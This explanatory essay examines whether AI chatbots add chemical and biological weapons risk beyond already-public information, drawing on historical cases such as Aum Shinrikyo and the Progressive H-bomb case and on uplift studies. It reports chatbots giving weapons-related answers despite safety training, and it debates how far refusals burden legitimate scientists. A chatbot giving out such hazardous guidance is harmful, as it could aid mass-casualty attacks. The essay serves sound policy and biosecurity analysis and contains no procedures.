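# Hazardous chemistry and biology explained by AI: does it add risk beyond what is already public?

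## What is the dispute about, and what terms does it need?

Chatbots, the conversational AI systems that companies build on large language models, can explain most of chemistry and biology to anyone who asks, including some knowledge relevant to weapons. Developers train them to withhold the dangerous part, with mixed success. When a chatbot explains it anyway and somebody objects, the developer often replies that the information was already public. People who work on AI safety and biosecurity disagree about how far that reply meets the objection. The answer affects which questions a chatbot should refuse and how much those refusals may fairly inconvenience the many biologists and chemists who ask for ordinary reasons.

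One such exchange took place in late April 2026, when The New York Times published *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons*. Experts whom AI companies had enlisted to vet their products shared more than a dozen conversations in which chatbots discussed obtaining, making and using biological weapons. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, said that in one test a chatbot answered questions "that I hadn't thought to ask it", and that he had to take a walk to clear his head. An anonymous scientist received about 8,000 words of instructions from a Google research tool, which he thought were partly wrong but would still significantly help someone with bad intentions. Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, one of seven specialists to whom the newspaper showed the transcripts, called some of the suggestions "remarkably creative and realistic". Gustavo Palacios,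 a virologist at Mount Sinai, was less worried about amateurs. He compared a virus to a Swiss watch and doubted that a do-it-yourself enthusiast could take one apart and put it back together.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all said the chats lacked the detail a person would need to cause harm. A Google spokesperson said the company's biologists had judged the Gemini chats, which came from an earlier model, to be publicly available information and not harmful. OpenAI's spokesperson said the example put to her did not "meaningfully increase someone's ability to cause real-world harm". Alexandra Sanderford of Anthropic distinguished "plausible-sounding text" from what someone would need to act.

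These differences are easily lost in summaries. SFist, a San Francisco news site, summarised the companies as saying that the outputs reflect public information and do not enable real-world harm, as though all three had made the same argument. The summary also combines two claims that don't imply each other, since a widely available text can still enable a particular reader to do something new, and an entirely original text can be useless to everyone.

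So Relman and Google could both be right about the text. They could agree on how accurate each sentence of a transcript is and which journal it came from, and still disagree about the risk, because the transcript doesn't show who would have got that far without the AI.

### The terms

*Dual-use knowledge* is knowledge that serves both legitimate work and deliberate harm. How a car's ignition works is a minor example, since both mechanics and thieves need to know it. In *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, a June 2026 guest post for Cremieux, an anonymous biologist objects that all technology is dual-use and that anyone who claims one technology is especially dangerous bears the burden of proof. One can dispute who bears that burden, but the biologist seems right that the label is very broad. Calling knowledge dual-use establishes that it could do harm, but not how much.

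*CBRN* stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, the usual grouping of weapons that can cause mass casualties. The four have little in common, so a chatbot that helps with one may not be much use for another. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) supports this for the one model it covers, whose results were most concerning in the radiological domain and least concerning in the biological one.

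*Uplift* is the increase in what a person can do with a given AI system, compared with what the same person can do with a stated alternative, called the *baseline*. Suppose that five of a hundred first-time bakers manage to make a loaf with no help, while twenty of a hundred similar people succeed with a cookbook and thirty of a hundred with a chatbot. The chatbot's uplift is ten more successes per hundred people if the baseline is the cookbook, and twenty-five if it is no help. A figure for uplift therefore means little without a stated baseline. Developers sometimes state the baseline in their own rules. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a safety framework that sets its CBRN threshold at "material uplift (beyond other publicly available research or tools)", and criticises the framework for leaving "material" undefined. Which baseline to use is a separate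 question, because uplift over the internet without AI differs from uplift over the AI models already available.

The *counterfactual* is what would have happened without the thing being assessed. Without the chatbot, one of those beginners might have asked a neighbour, watched a video, or given up and bought a loaf. Nobody can observe what a person who used the chatbot would have done without it, so researchers compare groups, and every baseline is an approximation of the counterfactual that someone chose.

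*Marginal risk* is the difference in risk between a world with a given system and a stated baseline world without it. Uplift concerns what a person can do, while marginal risk also depends on how many people try and what they are trying to do. Suppose amateur mechanics in a town botch ten engine repairs a year. A chatbot then makes each attempt more likely to succeed, but it also leads so many more people to try that the total rises to twelve. Every mechanic has gained uplift, and the marginal risk is two extra botched repairs a year. Large uplift may also add very little risk if almost nobody wants to do the thing it helps with.

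*Explicit knowledge* is knowledge that one person can write down and another can follow from the page, such as the weight of flour and the oven temperature. *Tacit knowledge* is practical skill and judgement that people gain by doing and find hard to put into words, such as how dough feels when it has been kneaded enough. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* gives an example from biology, saying that all the textbooks on earth will not enable a theatre student to measure out a tiny volume of liquid without contaminating it. The boundary between the two kinds of knowledge may not be firm. Jasper Götting, a researcher at the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, told Transformer that people may call some knowledge tacit only because they need years of experience to connect its many scattered pieces and hold them in their heads. If he is right, some of what looks like practical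 skill is really a large amount of explicit knowledge, which a language model can hold.

### Three questions in one sentence

When people say that hazardous information "was already public", they tend to conflate three questions: whether the text exists elsewhere, whether the person asking the AI would have found and understood it, and whether having it changes what that person can do.

Suppose a man's old car will not start. The factory manual is public, but it is a 600-page scan in German, filed online under an engine code he has never heard of. He would almost certainly not have found it, and could not have read it if he had. A chatbot now tells him, in his own language, which part to check. He can fix a loose cable with that help, but if the cylinder head has to come off, he knows more than he did and still cannot do the repair, because he has no hoist, torque wrench or practice.

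Whether a text exists elsewhere is the easiest of these questions to check, since it needs only a search, though some texts are more available than others. Alexe (2026), in *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface*, compared one chatbot's answers about a virus with the scientific literature and found them broadly consistent with public knowledge. The answers were not complete protocols, but she judged them accurate enough to be meaningful to someone with training and a laboratory, and she thought the danger lay in gathering legitimate knowledge in one accessible place. Her test was small and informal, covered one platform, and had no comparison group, so it supports her finding about public availability better than her worry about misuse.

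OpenAI had discussed how AI could help people find and understand public information three years before the transcripts appeared. In March 2023 it published a system card, a document on a model's risks and safeguards, as an appendix to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Its red teamers, experts who probe a system as an adversary would, had put the same questions about unconventional weapons to GPT-4 and to traditional search engines. GPT-4 shortened the research, in some cases by several hours with no loss of accuracy. OpenAI concluded that a key driver of risk was the model's ability to produce "publicly accessible but difficult-to-find information" and compile it in a way non-experts could understand. It expected the material to be most useful to individuals and non-state groups without formal scientific training.

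In that remark, OpenAI accepted that the information is public but still treated it as a risk. It did not claim that the risk was large. In the same pages it described information as one "ingredient" among several, alongside materials and laboratory equipment that export controls and licensing make hard to get, and said that access to GPT-4 was insufficient on its own. Many of the model's answers, especially the longer ones, were vague, impractical or wrong. The comparison was also rough, with questions that the testers picked themselves, and the model is now several generations old. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still states the problem in nearly the same form: the information is already on the internet, and general-purpose AI lets novices reach it and put it in context faster than searching alone would.

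A change in what a person can do is much harder to establish, and the quality of the text is a poor guide to it. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, the model passed the threshold for expert-level interactive instruction in all the CBRN domains, and experts rated between 19% and 69% of conversations at that level. The measured uplift did not match these ratings. In chemistry, the evaluation detected no gain in scientific accuracy, although help with the practical side of improving an existing plan came close to the level the framework counts as material. A better plan on paper also may not lead to a better result in the laboratory. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) therefore separates "knowledge-based" uplift from the "real" uplift that appears in laboratory work, and notes that few researchers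 had publicly and systematically tried to measure real uplift.

The answers also depend on who is asking. A trained virologist would have found most of the text without a chatbot and can do a good deal with it, while a beginner would have found little of it and can do much less. A chatbot may well add the most information for the people least able to use it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, draws a similar distinction between lone actors, who mainly gain information and help with troubleshooting but remain short of expertise and physical means, and organised groups, which can pool skills and facilities to turn information into capability. It recommends that evaluators report uplift separately for each kind of user.

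The companies' replies of April 2026 seem to answer these three questions only in part. Google's spokesperson mainly addressed whether the text exists elsewhere, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's addressed whether it changes what a person can do. The same New York Times report also covered a physician whom Indian police accused of trying to extract a toxin, and who had consulted ChatGPT and AI-powered Google searches. On that case, OpenAI's spokesperson instead said that, going by public accounts, the physician had sought information already accessible online. None of the replies the newspaper printed addressed whether the person asking would have found and understood the material unaided, though OpenAI itself had called this a key driver of risk in 2023.

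Journalists also conflate the questions. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, a summary of a Wall Street Journal investigation from July 2026, leaves open whether chatbots create new risks or "simply make it easier" to find information that is already public. Both can be true, because making information easier to find creates a new risk if the difficulty of finding it was what stopped somebody.

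### The library and the tutor

There are two broad positions. One is that a chatbot only repeats public information, and the real obstacles are physical. Lentzos, Littlewood and colleagues (2024), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, hold that "much, if not all" of the information is already available to anyone with above-average search skills. Their main argument is that living organisms change and respond to handling in ways nobody can fully predict, so a would-be weapon maker faces a long course of trial and error. Having the skill to handle pathogens throughout that process is a greater barrier than obtaining them. They also argue that if the work were simple, more states and terrorist groups would have succeeded.

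They accept that language models may make dual-use knowledge easier for non-experts to reach and so lower barriers to misuse. By saying "above average", they also imply that a chatbot could help with finding and understanding the information, because many people do not search that well. Their case holds only if the later barriers are as high as they say and a chatbot does little to lower them.

The other view is that a chatbot gives many people a patient tutor they never had. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of January 2026, Dario Amodei fears that a model could spend weeks or months walking a person of average ability through a process that would otherwise go wrong, much as technical support helps someone fix a computer they do not understand. His concern is therefore "not merely fixed or static knowledge". He also says it was never true that everything was on Google, because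 genomes are freely available but certain key steps and a great deal of practical know-how are not. Amodei runs Anthropic and has seen test results that outsiders have not, so readers have to take part of his argument on trust.

Amodei runs the company whose representative, Sanderford, told The New York Times that plausible text is a long way from what someone would need to act. The two statements are compatible because Sanderford was judging a finished piece of text, while Amodei is worried about a conversation that continues after the first attempt fails. An expert who reads a transcript can judge whether the advice is sound, but not whether the AI would have corrected the mistake of a beginner who came back the next day with a spoiled culture.

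The positions differ most over trial and error. Lentzos and colleagues regard it as the barrier that information cannot remove, while Amodei thinks a tutor shortens it. If Lentzos and colleagues are right, beginners with a chatbot should produce better plans than beginners with a search engine but fail in the lab about as often. If Amodei is right, they should fail less often, and the gap should widen as models improve. Researchers have begun to test both predictions on harmless laboratory tasks.

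## What does it mean for hazardous knowledge to be public?

People usually call information public when somebody has released it and no rule stops anyone from reading it, but this definition is too coarse for judging risk because it leaves out how much work a particular person would still have to do to use the information. By this definition, a thesis in the basement of one university library is as public as a video with ten million views.

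Information about a house can be more or less available to a burglar, even if nobody has kept any of it secret.

| Degree of availability | What it means for the house |
|---|---|
| Published somewhere | The builder's plans sit in a box in the council archive. |
| Findable by a layperson | The council scans the plans and lists them by address. |
| Understandable to that person | Someone explains in plain words what the symbols on the plans stand for. |
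| Gathered in one place | A web page shows the plans next to the owners' posts about their holiday. |
| Sorted from false versions | The page says which of three plans is current, and that a rumour about the alarm is wrong. |
| Fitted to the person's situation | Someone tells this burglar, who has no car and works nights, which day would suit him. |

Every fact in the table was available to anyone from the start, but the burglar has less work left in each successive row, and each piece of that work stops some people. The web page saves a professional an afternoon. Without it, a bored teenager might have believed the rumour about the alarm and given up.

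The degrees need not come in this order. A specialist handbook, for example, gathers and sorts material that most people can't understand. When developers reply that a text exists elsewhere, they address only the top row of the table, or the top two if a layperson could have found the text. Governments, judges and journal editors had to consider the other rows long before chatbots existed.

### Selecting and sorting

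In the spring of 1964, before China had tested a bomb, the weapons laboratory at Livermore in California began an experiment to find out whether one more country, the "Nth", could design a nuclear weapon without access to secrets. The laboratory hired three physicists who were fresh out of school and had no prior knowledge of the subject, according to Gizmodo's *The U.S. Government Just Declassified Cold War-Era Docs About DIY Nukes*. Working only from unclassified sources, they produced within three years what the National Security Archive, a Washington organisation that publishes declassified records, calls a "credible" design. They later learned that their device, if built and tested, would have exploded with about the force of the Hiroshima bomb, according to the Archive's *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's* (2003).

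The laboratory, then called the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory, classified the physicists' report as secret restricted data, although they had drawn only on the open literature. In 1995 the Energy Department released a heavily redacted summary. It had removed the bibliography of unclassified publications that the physicists had read.

That cut makes some sense if being public is a matter of degree rather than a yes-or-no matter. Anyone could already read every item on the list, but the list would have shown a newcomer which items to read, a selection the physicists had needed years of reading to make. Officials may also just have been overcautious, as they often are with nuclear papers. The experiment is good evidence that trained physicists with three paid years could get a design out of the open literature. It is very weak evidence about anyone else, because the three could understand the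 literature before they began.

Fifteen years later the same issue came to court. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had written an article for The Progressive, a political magazine, explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. In February 1979 the magazine asked the Department of Energy to check the article's accuracy. The department replied that much of it was secret and offered to help rewrite those parts. The magazine refused, and the government sued to stop publication.

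The magazine argued that the article contained only data already in the public domain, which any diligent seeker could find. *The United States vs. The Progressive*, a set of affidavits that the magazine printed, includes the opinion that many competent scientists could have reached the basic concept from public documents and ordinary reasoning. The government said that some of the material had never appeared anywhere. It also claimed, as Judge Robert Warren recorded in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), that the state may censor even information from the public domain if, when "drawn together, synthesized and collated", it threatens immediate and irreparable harm.

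Warren sided with the government. He found that the article contained vital concepts that were not public, so the case doesn't show how he would have ruled on an article compiled entirely from public sources. But much of his reasoning is about compilation. He wrote that public sources were scattered and suggested several possible designs, and that none described the right one correctly. Morland had needed enough expertise to tell relevant information from irrelevant. Warren did not think the article was a do-it-yourself guide, since a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and a team of scientists, but he thought it could give a medium-sized nation "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys". He recalled that French physicists in the late 1930s had left a seemingly elementary point out of an equation, and that no nuclear physicist noticed for about a year.

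Erwin Knoll, the magazine's editor, told Minnesota Public Radio (1979) that under the injunction he could not confirm or deny what other people had published, in case he gave a clue to what was in the article. A confirmation from Knoll, even with no physics in it, would have let readers know which published account to believe.

The value of such confirmation depends on how people find out that they are wrong. Suppose a procedure has six steps, and published sources give three versions of each step, only one of which works. Someone who learns only at the end whether the whole procedure succeeded may need up to 729 attempts (three to the sixth power). Someone who can check each step along the way needs at most eighteen trials, three for each step. A list of the right versions therefore saves far more work for the person who cannot check each step.

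The government gave up on the injunction after other newspapers printed the information. *The H-Bomb Case* puts the length of the censorship at six months and nineteen days. The Progressive ran the article in November 1979, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.)*. It is hard to know whether the article ever saved a weapons programme any time, because a government that used it to avoid a failed approach would have no reason to say so.

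### Cookbooks and milk

By the mid-1990s the worry had moved to the internet and to much simpler weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* lists newspaper headlines from the time, including one about a teenage bomb-builder who had lost fingers and who, police said, had got his plans from the internet. In 1996 Congress ordered the U.S. Department of Justice to study the matter, and the department produced its *1997 report on the availability of bombmaking information*.

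The department found that terrorist "cookbooks" were readily available, online and elsewhere. According to a paper in the files of the Clinton White House's Domestic Policy Council, law enforcement believed this wider availability would continue to play a significant role in terrorism. Senator Dianne Feinstein had proposed a new offence, and the department supported legislation. The legislation took three Congresses to pass, partly because of concerns about free speech. The resulting law, as the Congressional Research Service summarises it, punishes people who teach or distribute such information if they intend it to be used for a violent federal crime or know that the recipient intends to use it for one, but it does not ban the cookbooks themselves.

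In 1997 officials were alarmed because the information was public, but in 2005 the president of the National Academy of Sciences used the same kind of fact to argue for calm.

In May 2005 PNAS, the journal of the National Academy of Sciences, was about to publish a mathematical model by Lawrence Wein and Yifan Liu of Stanford University. It estimated how many people a terrorist could poison by putting botulinum toxin into the American milk supply. Stewart Simonson, an assistant secretary at the Department of Health and Human Services, asked the journal not to publish the paper, calling it a "road map for terrorists". The journal waited four weeks, met government representatives, and published it on 28 June, according to The Scientist's *PNAS publishes bioterror paper after all*. BioEd Online's *Bioterror paper gets online* adds that the journal made no substantive changes and that Simonson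 remained critical. HealthDay's *Bioterrorists Could Poison Milk Supply With Botulism* reports his complaint that if the consequences were dire, his department would have to deal with them, not the academy.

The academy's president, Bruce Alberts, defended the decision in an accompanying editorial, *Modeling attacks on the food supply* (2005). He wrote that all the critical information a terrorist could use was "immediately accessible on the World Wide Web through a simple Google search", as quoted in Reason's *Bioterrorism*.

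In 1997, Justice Department officials were asking how much danger came from all the information already available, while Alberts was asking how much one more paper added to it. Both could be right, because a single paper can add very little even when the total danger is large.

Alberts's test was still narrow, because a search shows only that someone who already knows what to look for can find each fact. Simonson objected to how the paper arranged the facts, pointing out the vulnerable places in the chain from cow to consumer one after another. Public facts can be more useful when they are collected, as roads are on a map. Alberts needed to show that the collected facts gave an attacker little help, and he could not show that by finding each one separately.

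That picture may have been wrong. Milton Leitenberg, an arms-control scholar at the University of Maryland, criticised the model in the National Academies' *Bioterrorism and the Food Supply*, a chapter of workshop papers. He argued that three of its main inputs were each uncertain by a factor of a thousand or more, so if all three errors inflated the estimate, the true death toll could be a billionth of it. The milk industry had also already strengthened its pasteurisation, and people had told Wein so before he submitted the paper. If Leitenberg is right, the paper gathered public facts without assessing them well, and would have misled a terrorist who relied on it about how easy the attack was.

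Leitenberg similarly judged virtually all the instructions then circulating online to be useless, apart from professional papers. One manual from extremist websites was good, and its compiler had spliced it together from the methods sections of several scientific papers. Leitenberg thought it was worthless to anyone without training and facilities, and unnecessary for anyone who had them. This overlooks people with some relevant training, such as a biologist from a neighbouring field, who might save some time with it.

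### Drawing attention to what is known

In the same chapter, Clay Detlefsen of the International Dairy Foods Association objected that the debate about dangerous publications seems to end once somebody says that terrorists already know it all. He thought the word "terrorist" was too narrow, because police also worry about disturbed or malicious people who copy what they see in the news. Such people may never have searched for the information, because the idea hadn't occurred to them, but more than 500 newspapers around the world had carried the milk story.

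The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Information Hazards* (2011), defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. One of the two ways he sorts these hazards is by the harm that results. In weapons cases, the harm is that an enemy may grow stronger, but his list also includes damage to markets and social norms, errors and biases, spoiled experiences (such as learning how a film ends), risks from computer systems, and risks from technological development generally.

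He also sorts them by what passes from one person to another, and here he distinguishes six modes:

- A *data hazard* comes from specific detail, such as a blueprint.
- An *idea hazard* comes from a general idea, even without the detail. Merely showing that something is possible can be enough for a capable developer.
- An *attention hazard* comes from pointing at an especially potent idea or fact, even one that is already "known".
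- A *template hazard* comes from an example that others imitate, such as a bad role model.
- A *signaling hazard* comes from what a message reveals about its sender.
- An *evocation hazard* comes from the manner of telling, as when a vivid account stirs up something that dry prose would not.

The argument that information "was already public" mainly addresses the risk of releasing data. Bostrom rejects it for the risk of drawing attention to an idea, and calls it a mistake to suppose that further discussion can do no harm once the idea is in the public domain. Someone who wants to do harm has countless ways to choose from, and anyone who points out the promising ones shortens the search. Bostrom only catalogues such hazards, and he explicitly does not try to determine how common or serious they are, or how they compare with the benefits of information.

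The best-known evidence is a message that Ayman al-Zawahiri, then Osama bin Laden's deputy, wrote to a colleague in April 1999. He said that al-Qaeda had become aware of biological weapons only "when the enemy drew our attention to them" by saying repeatedly how simple they were to produce. American forces and their allies later captured the message in Afghanistan, and Leitenberg quotes it to argue that exaggerated warnings create the interest they warn about. This is only one remark, but Zawahiri had no audience to impress. He became interested because of general talk about how easy such weapons were to produce, which had no technical content.

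The captured papers also show that Zawahiri had obtained photocopies of journal articles through a sympathetic scientist, but Leitenberg found no sign that the group had begun any laboratory work. Attention to these weapons and access to published articles were evidently not enough to produce one.

In an older example from *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018), Western powers publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva protocols. Japan concluded that those powers thought the weapons useful, which inspired its own programme.

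Lewis and colleagues also offer a way to decide when "already public" is a good answer. They count information as highly hazardous only if it adds significantly to the harm someone could do "over what is already widely available". The word "widely" sets the comparison well below the top row of the scale. The answer also depends on who the likely wrongdoers are. If they are few and sophisticated, they probably know an easily discovered fact already or will soon work it out, so publishing it adds little risk and helps defenders. Publicising even an easily discovered fact can be risky when the likely wrongdoers are many and unsophisticated, because many of them would not discover it alone.

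Lewis and colleagues compare a dangerous project to a puzzle. Each piece is more hazardous when more of the other pieces are known, and the hardest piece to discover is the most hazardous. So if most of the information is already public, that can be a reason for more caution about the rest. Revealing the last piece of a ten-piece puzzle completes it if the other nine are public, but helps very little if only two are.

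### Who else needs the literature

The same reasoning became harder to defend in September 2011, when the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference in Malta that his laboratory had made H5N1 bird flu contagious in a mammal. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who works in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had reached the same general conclusion through a different experiment. Every mutation in Fouchier's virus already occurred in natural strains, but here too the combination was new.

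Opponents feared that publishing the sequences would make it much easier for a malicious actor to create a dangerous strain. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended against publishing the papers as submitted. Influenza researchers halted work of this type while governments, the World Health Organization and professional societies held meetings. The board changed its position after the papers were revised, and Nature and Science published them in 2012. The moratorium eventually ended for the most part, with new rules for vetting proposals before funding. Lewis and colleagues consider the arguments about publication largely unresolved.

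The argument for publishing was that people who monitor bird flu need to know which mutations to look for. Of 860 people with laboratory-confirmed H5N1 between 2003 and 2018, 454 died. Lewis and colleagues suggest counting nature as one of the bad actors, because secrecy helps the virus evolving in birds, just as disclosure helps a person who wants to misuse it. Anyone who considers only the risk of misuse will always favour secrecy.

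Alberts had argued more broadly in 2005 that defences improve when scientists whom nobody thought to consult can read a finding, criticise it and build on it. If only government contractors do such analyses, in secret, he wrote, the officials and members of the public who need a warning don't get one, and the government may badly misjudge the danger. The milk paper supports his argument, because secrecy had helped to produce its alarming estimate. According to Detlefsen, Wein had relied on research into other foods, and the reassuring studies that used milk were not publicly available.

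However, openness did not correct that estimate as smoothly as Alberts promised. His editorial welcomed the challenges scientists planned to publish, but Leitenberg says that PNAS had already turned down his short critique, that The Washington Post declined it, and that Nature never replied. It appeared in the workshop volume, which far fewer people would have seen.

A case from 2013 shows more directly the harm that withholding information can do. Researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralise, and with the journal's agreement they kept its genetic sequence out of public databases. This was considerate, but it also kept most other laboratories from working on a treatment. When some of them received samples, they found that an existing antitoxin worked after all. While the sequence stayed private, doctors and regulators understood the threat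 less well than they could have.

Secrecy works least well when it is imposed late. The Progressive became famous for an article that few people would otherwise have read. Journalists already had a preprint of the milk paper when the journal agreed to delay it, and Wein summarised it in The New York Times during the delay. Bostrom mentions *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by a British intelligence officer that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. He adds that an adversary who notices an attempt to conceal an idea may infer that it is valuable. Lewis and colleagues make the same point about public disputes over whether a paper should have been published, which draw attention to the paper and let bad actors learn what experts fear.

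These are strong reasons to keep published work available, but weaker reasons to explain it to everyone who asks. Refusing to explain a paper doesn't remove it from the journal, so a virologist can still read it. Lewis and colleagues look for options between full disclosure and secrecy that help defenders more than attackers. The possibilities they list include checking who gets access, not drawing attention to a possible misuse, and writing in jargon that professionals read easily and others do not. They warned in 2018 that such barriers might stop working if scientific literature became more accessible, and a chatbot will translate jargon for anyone who asks.

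## How much of the difficulty of making a weapon lies in knowledge?

If a reader who understood a paper's jargon would still be unable to make a weapon, a chatbot that explains the jargon adds little risk. The added risk therefore depends partly on how much of the difficulty is a lack of knowledge, and on whether the missing knowledge can be written down.

### From intention to harm

To attack people with a chemical or biological weapon, someone has to choose it over simpler means, plan the work, get the materials, produce the agent, and deliver it, all without being noticed. The obstacles differ by step, roughly as follows.

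| Stage | What tends to stop people | How far a good explanation helps |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | Lack of motive; easier weapons | It may suggest the idea, or put someone off |
| Planning | Lack of explicit knowledge; conflicting sources | A great deal |
| Materials | Controls on sales; money; fear of leaving a trace | Somewhat, since knowing what one needs is not having it |
| Production | Lack of tacit knowledge, facilities and time | Disputed |
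| Delivery | Lack of tacit knowledge; no safe way to test | Disputed |
| Avoiding detection | Poor organisation; bad luck | Little |

Failure at any one stage can end the project, so help with planning matters only if the person can also complete the other stages. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) makes this point about biology, where no harm can occur until somebody has physically tested and released something. It concluded that the chatbots then available did not meaningfully increase the risk beyond that of having the internet. It also found that nobody had yet produced a detailed model, or good data, on how better access to information raises risk across all the stages. The conclusion about chatbots is dated because they have since changed, but the lack of a detailed model and good data still makes the risk hard to quantify.

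Motive comes before everything else in the table. Universities graduate thousands of biologists and chemists every year who could do the laboratory work better than most terrorists, and almost none of them attack anyone. More information makes no difference to them, because they already have it and don't want to use it for an attack. However, Second Thoughts' *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* suggests that large economic shifts might leave more people disgruntled enough to take an interest, and that robotics and automated laboratories might reduce the competence they would need.

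### A cult with money and scientists

The most relevant people for this question are those who tried to make such a weapon. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese apocalyptic cult, ran the most extensive non-government biological weapons programme yet uncovered. Danzig, Sageman and Leighton (2011) investigated it in *Aum Shinrikyo*, a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Their team interviewed key members, some of them on death row. Philipp Bleek, who worked on the early research, summarises the findings in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*.

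By 1995 the cult Aum Shinrikyo had about 10,000 members and about two dozen properties in Japan. It spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of its biological programme had done doctoral studies in virology, and another senior member was a physician. In 1990 and again in 1993, the cult spread large amounts of what it hoped were deadly biological agents in and around Tokyo. As far as anyone knows, no one fell ill. One member reportedly slipped into a production tank and nearly drowned, but did not fall ill. The cult's leader, Shoko Asahara, decided that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

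The cult had enough money and motive, but it seems never to have obtained a harmful strain, partly because it avoided legitimate suppliers for fear that the police would trace an order. Its chief biologist had studied viruses and lacked practical experience with bacteria. The organisation was also erratic. When police arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase in 1990, the cult took this as the start of a raid and dismantled its weapons facilities. Bleek thinks a group that overcame any one of these obstacles would probably have been stopped by another. But he also blames much of the failure on bungling, and a more careful group might make fewer mistakes.

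*Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) uses Aum as an example of a group that could have got helpful information from a chatbot, while granting that the cult also failed for other reasons. It argues that a language model, unlike a search engine, can point out things the user did not know to ask about. That seems right, and a virologist struggling with bacteria could plausibly have benefited. However, advice would have been wasted on the cult, which had tested one of its products on mice, seen no ill effects, and sprayed it around the capital anyway.

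Aum was more successful with chemistry. On 20 March 1995, members released a nerve agent on the Tokyo underground. The attack killed thirteen people and injured more than 5,500, according to Zanders in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*. It still fell far short of the apocalypse Asahara wanted to bring about.

### What a written protocol leaves out

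Terrorist groups work in secret, often with the wrong people, so their failures don't show clearly how much knowledge alone helps. Governments have had fewer of these problems. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a political scientist at George Mason University, conducted an oral history of the American and Soviet biological weapons programmes. She said in an interview with Hear This Idea (*Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*) that analysts had wrongly treated biological weapons like nuclear ones, for which the main barrier is access to material and technology. Because most biological equipment is sold openly, they concluded that the weapons must be easy to make.

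The best evidence in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* is the history of a Soviet anthrax weapon. A Russian institute designed the weapon and sent extensive protocols and samples to a plant in Kazakhstan, but the plant's staff could not make it work. They filled the gaps in their knowledge only when a team from the institute came to work beside them. Adapting the protocol to local conditions then took three more years of experiments. The whole effort took five years, and the resulting weapon differed from the original.

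The plant in Kazakhstan had most of what a terrorist lacks, including the right organism, professional staff and state funding. It also had better instructions than any journal prints, so whatever it still needed must have been missing from those instructions. Ouagrham-Gormley describes several things that instructions leave out. Individuals have personal skills, some so unconscious that they could not describe them if asked. A team has knowledge that none of its members has alone. An organisation's work habits can also help or hinder learning, and those of covert programmes tend to hinder it because they keep people apart to avoid detection. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, adds the muscle memory and sense memory behind delicate laboratory procedures, which people learn from a mentor rather than from reading.

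The Soviet case is strong evidence that a protocol may not be enough even for professionals. It is weaker evidence about how much skill a small attack would need, because the Soviet Union wanted large quantities of a reliable military weapon, and a terrorist might settle for something much worse. The plant's staff also worked before anyone could watch a technique on video or send a photograph of a failed result to a stranger. James Revill and Catherine Jefferson think that discussions of biological weapons often neglect tacit knowledge, but also that information and communications technology has partly eroded it. If they are right, the barrier is real but falling, and evidence from the 1980s can't show how high it is now.

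### The reply from Norway

Brent and McKelvey's *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (RAND Corporation, 2025) argues that safety assessments rely far too much on tacit knowledge as a barrier. Its main historical case is Anders Behring Breivik, the Norwegian ultranationalist who built a large bomb for his attacks of July 2011. He had no real scientific training, learned what he needed from the internet, and left a detailed account of the work that was part laboratory notebook and part manual for imitators. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a University of Virginia blog post, reports the RAND paper's claim that his chemistry was easily more complex than the laboratory manipulations used in work with animal viruses.

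From this and other examples, Brent and McKelvey argue that "tacit knowledge" is a label for several separate abilities, such as choosing between alternatives or finding out why a step has failed, and that a language model can describe many of them in words. They then questioned three models from 2024 (Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) about a demanding task in virology, judged the guidance accurate, and concluded that models could already guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon. But one would expect accurate guidance in a dialogue on either view, since Ouagrham-Gormley's protocols were presumably accurate too.

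Part of the disagreement is about what "tacit knowledge" means. If it is whatever nobody has yet put into words, then every good explanation reduces it, and a patient enough tutor might remove most of it. Ouagrham-Gormley calls this definition too narrow. She accepts that people can put some know-how into words when they work side by side, but she thinks the rest can be passed on only through practice. She also argues that a beginner cannot tell good advice from bad. A cook who has never made custard may not know whether it has curdled or is just thick, and so can't describe the problem to whoever is helping.

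There is decent evidence that people can put more laboratory know-how into words than many biologists assumed. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports a 2025 written test of practical laboratory troubleshooting on which expert virologists averaged 22.1% in their own specialities and OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, likewise thinks that language models can substitute for knowledge that used to take decades of experience. A SecureBio essay calls the tacit knowledge barrier a myth, but SecureBio's Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) are more moderate in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*. They still say that hands-on know-how matters a great deal, though they found that wrong advice from the models had also held novices back in a laboratory trial.

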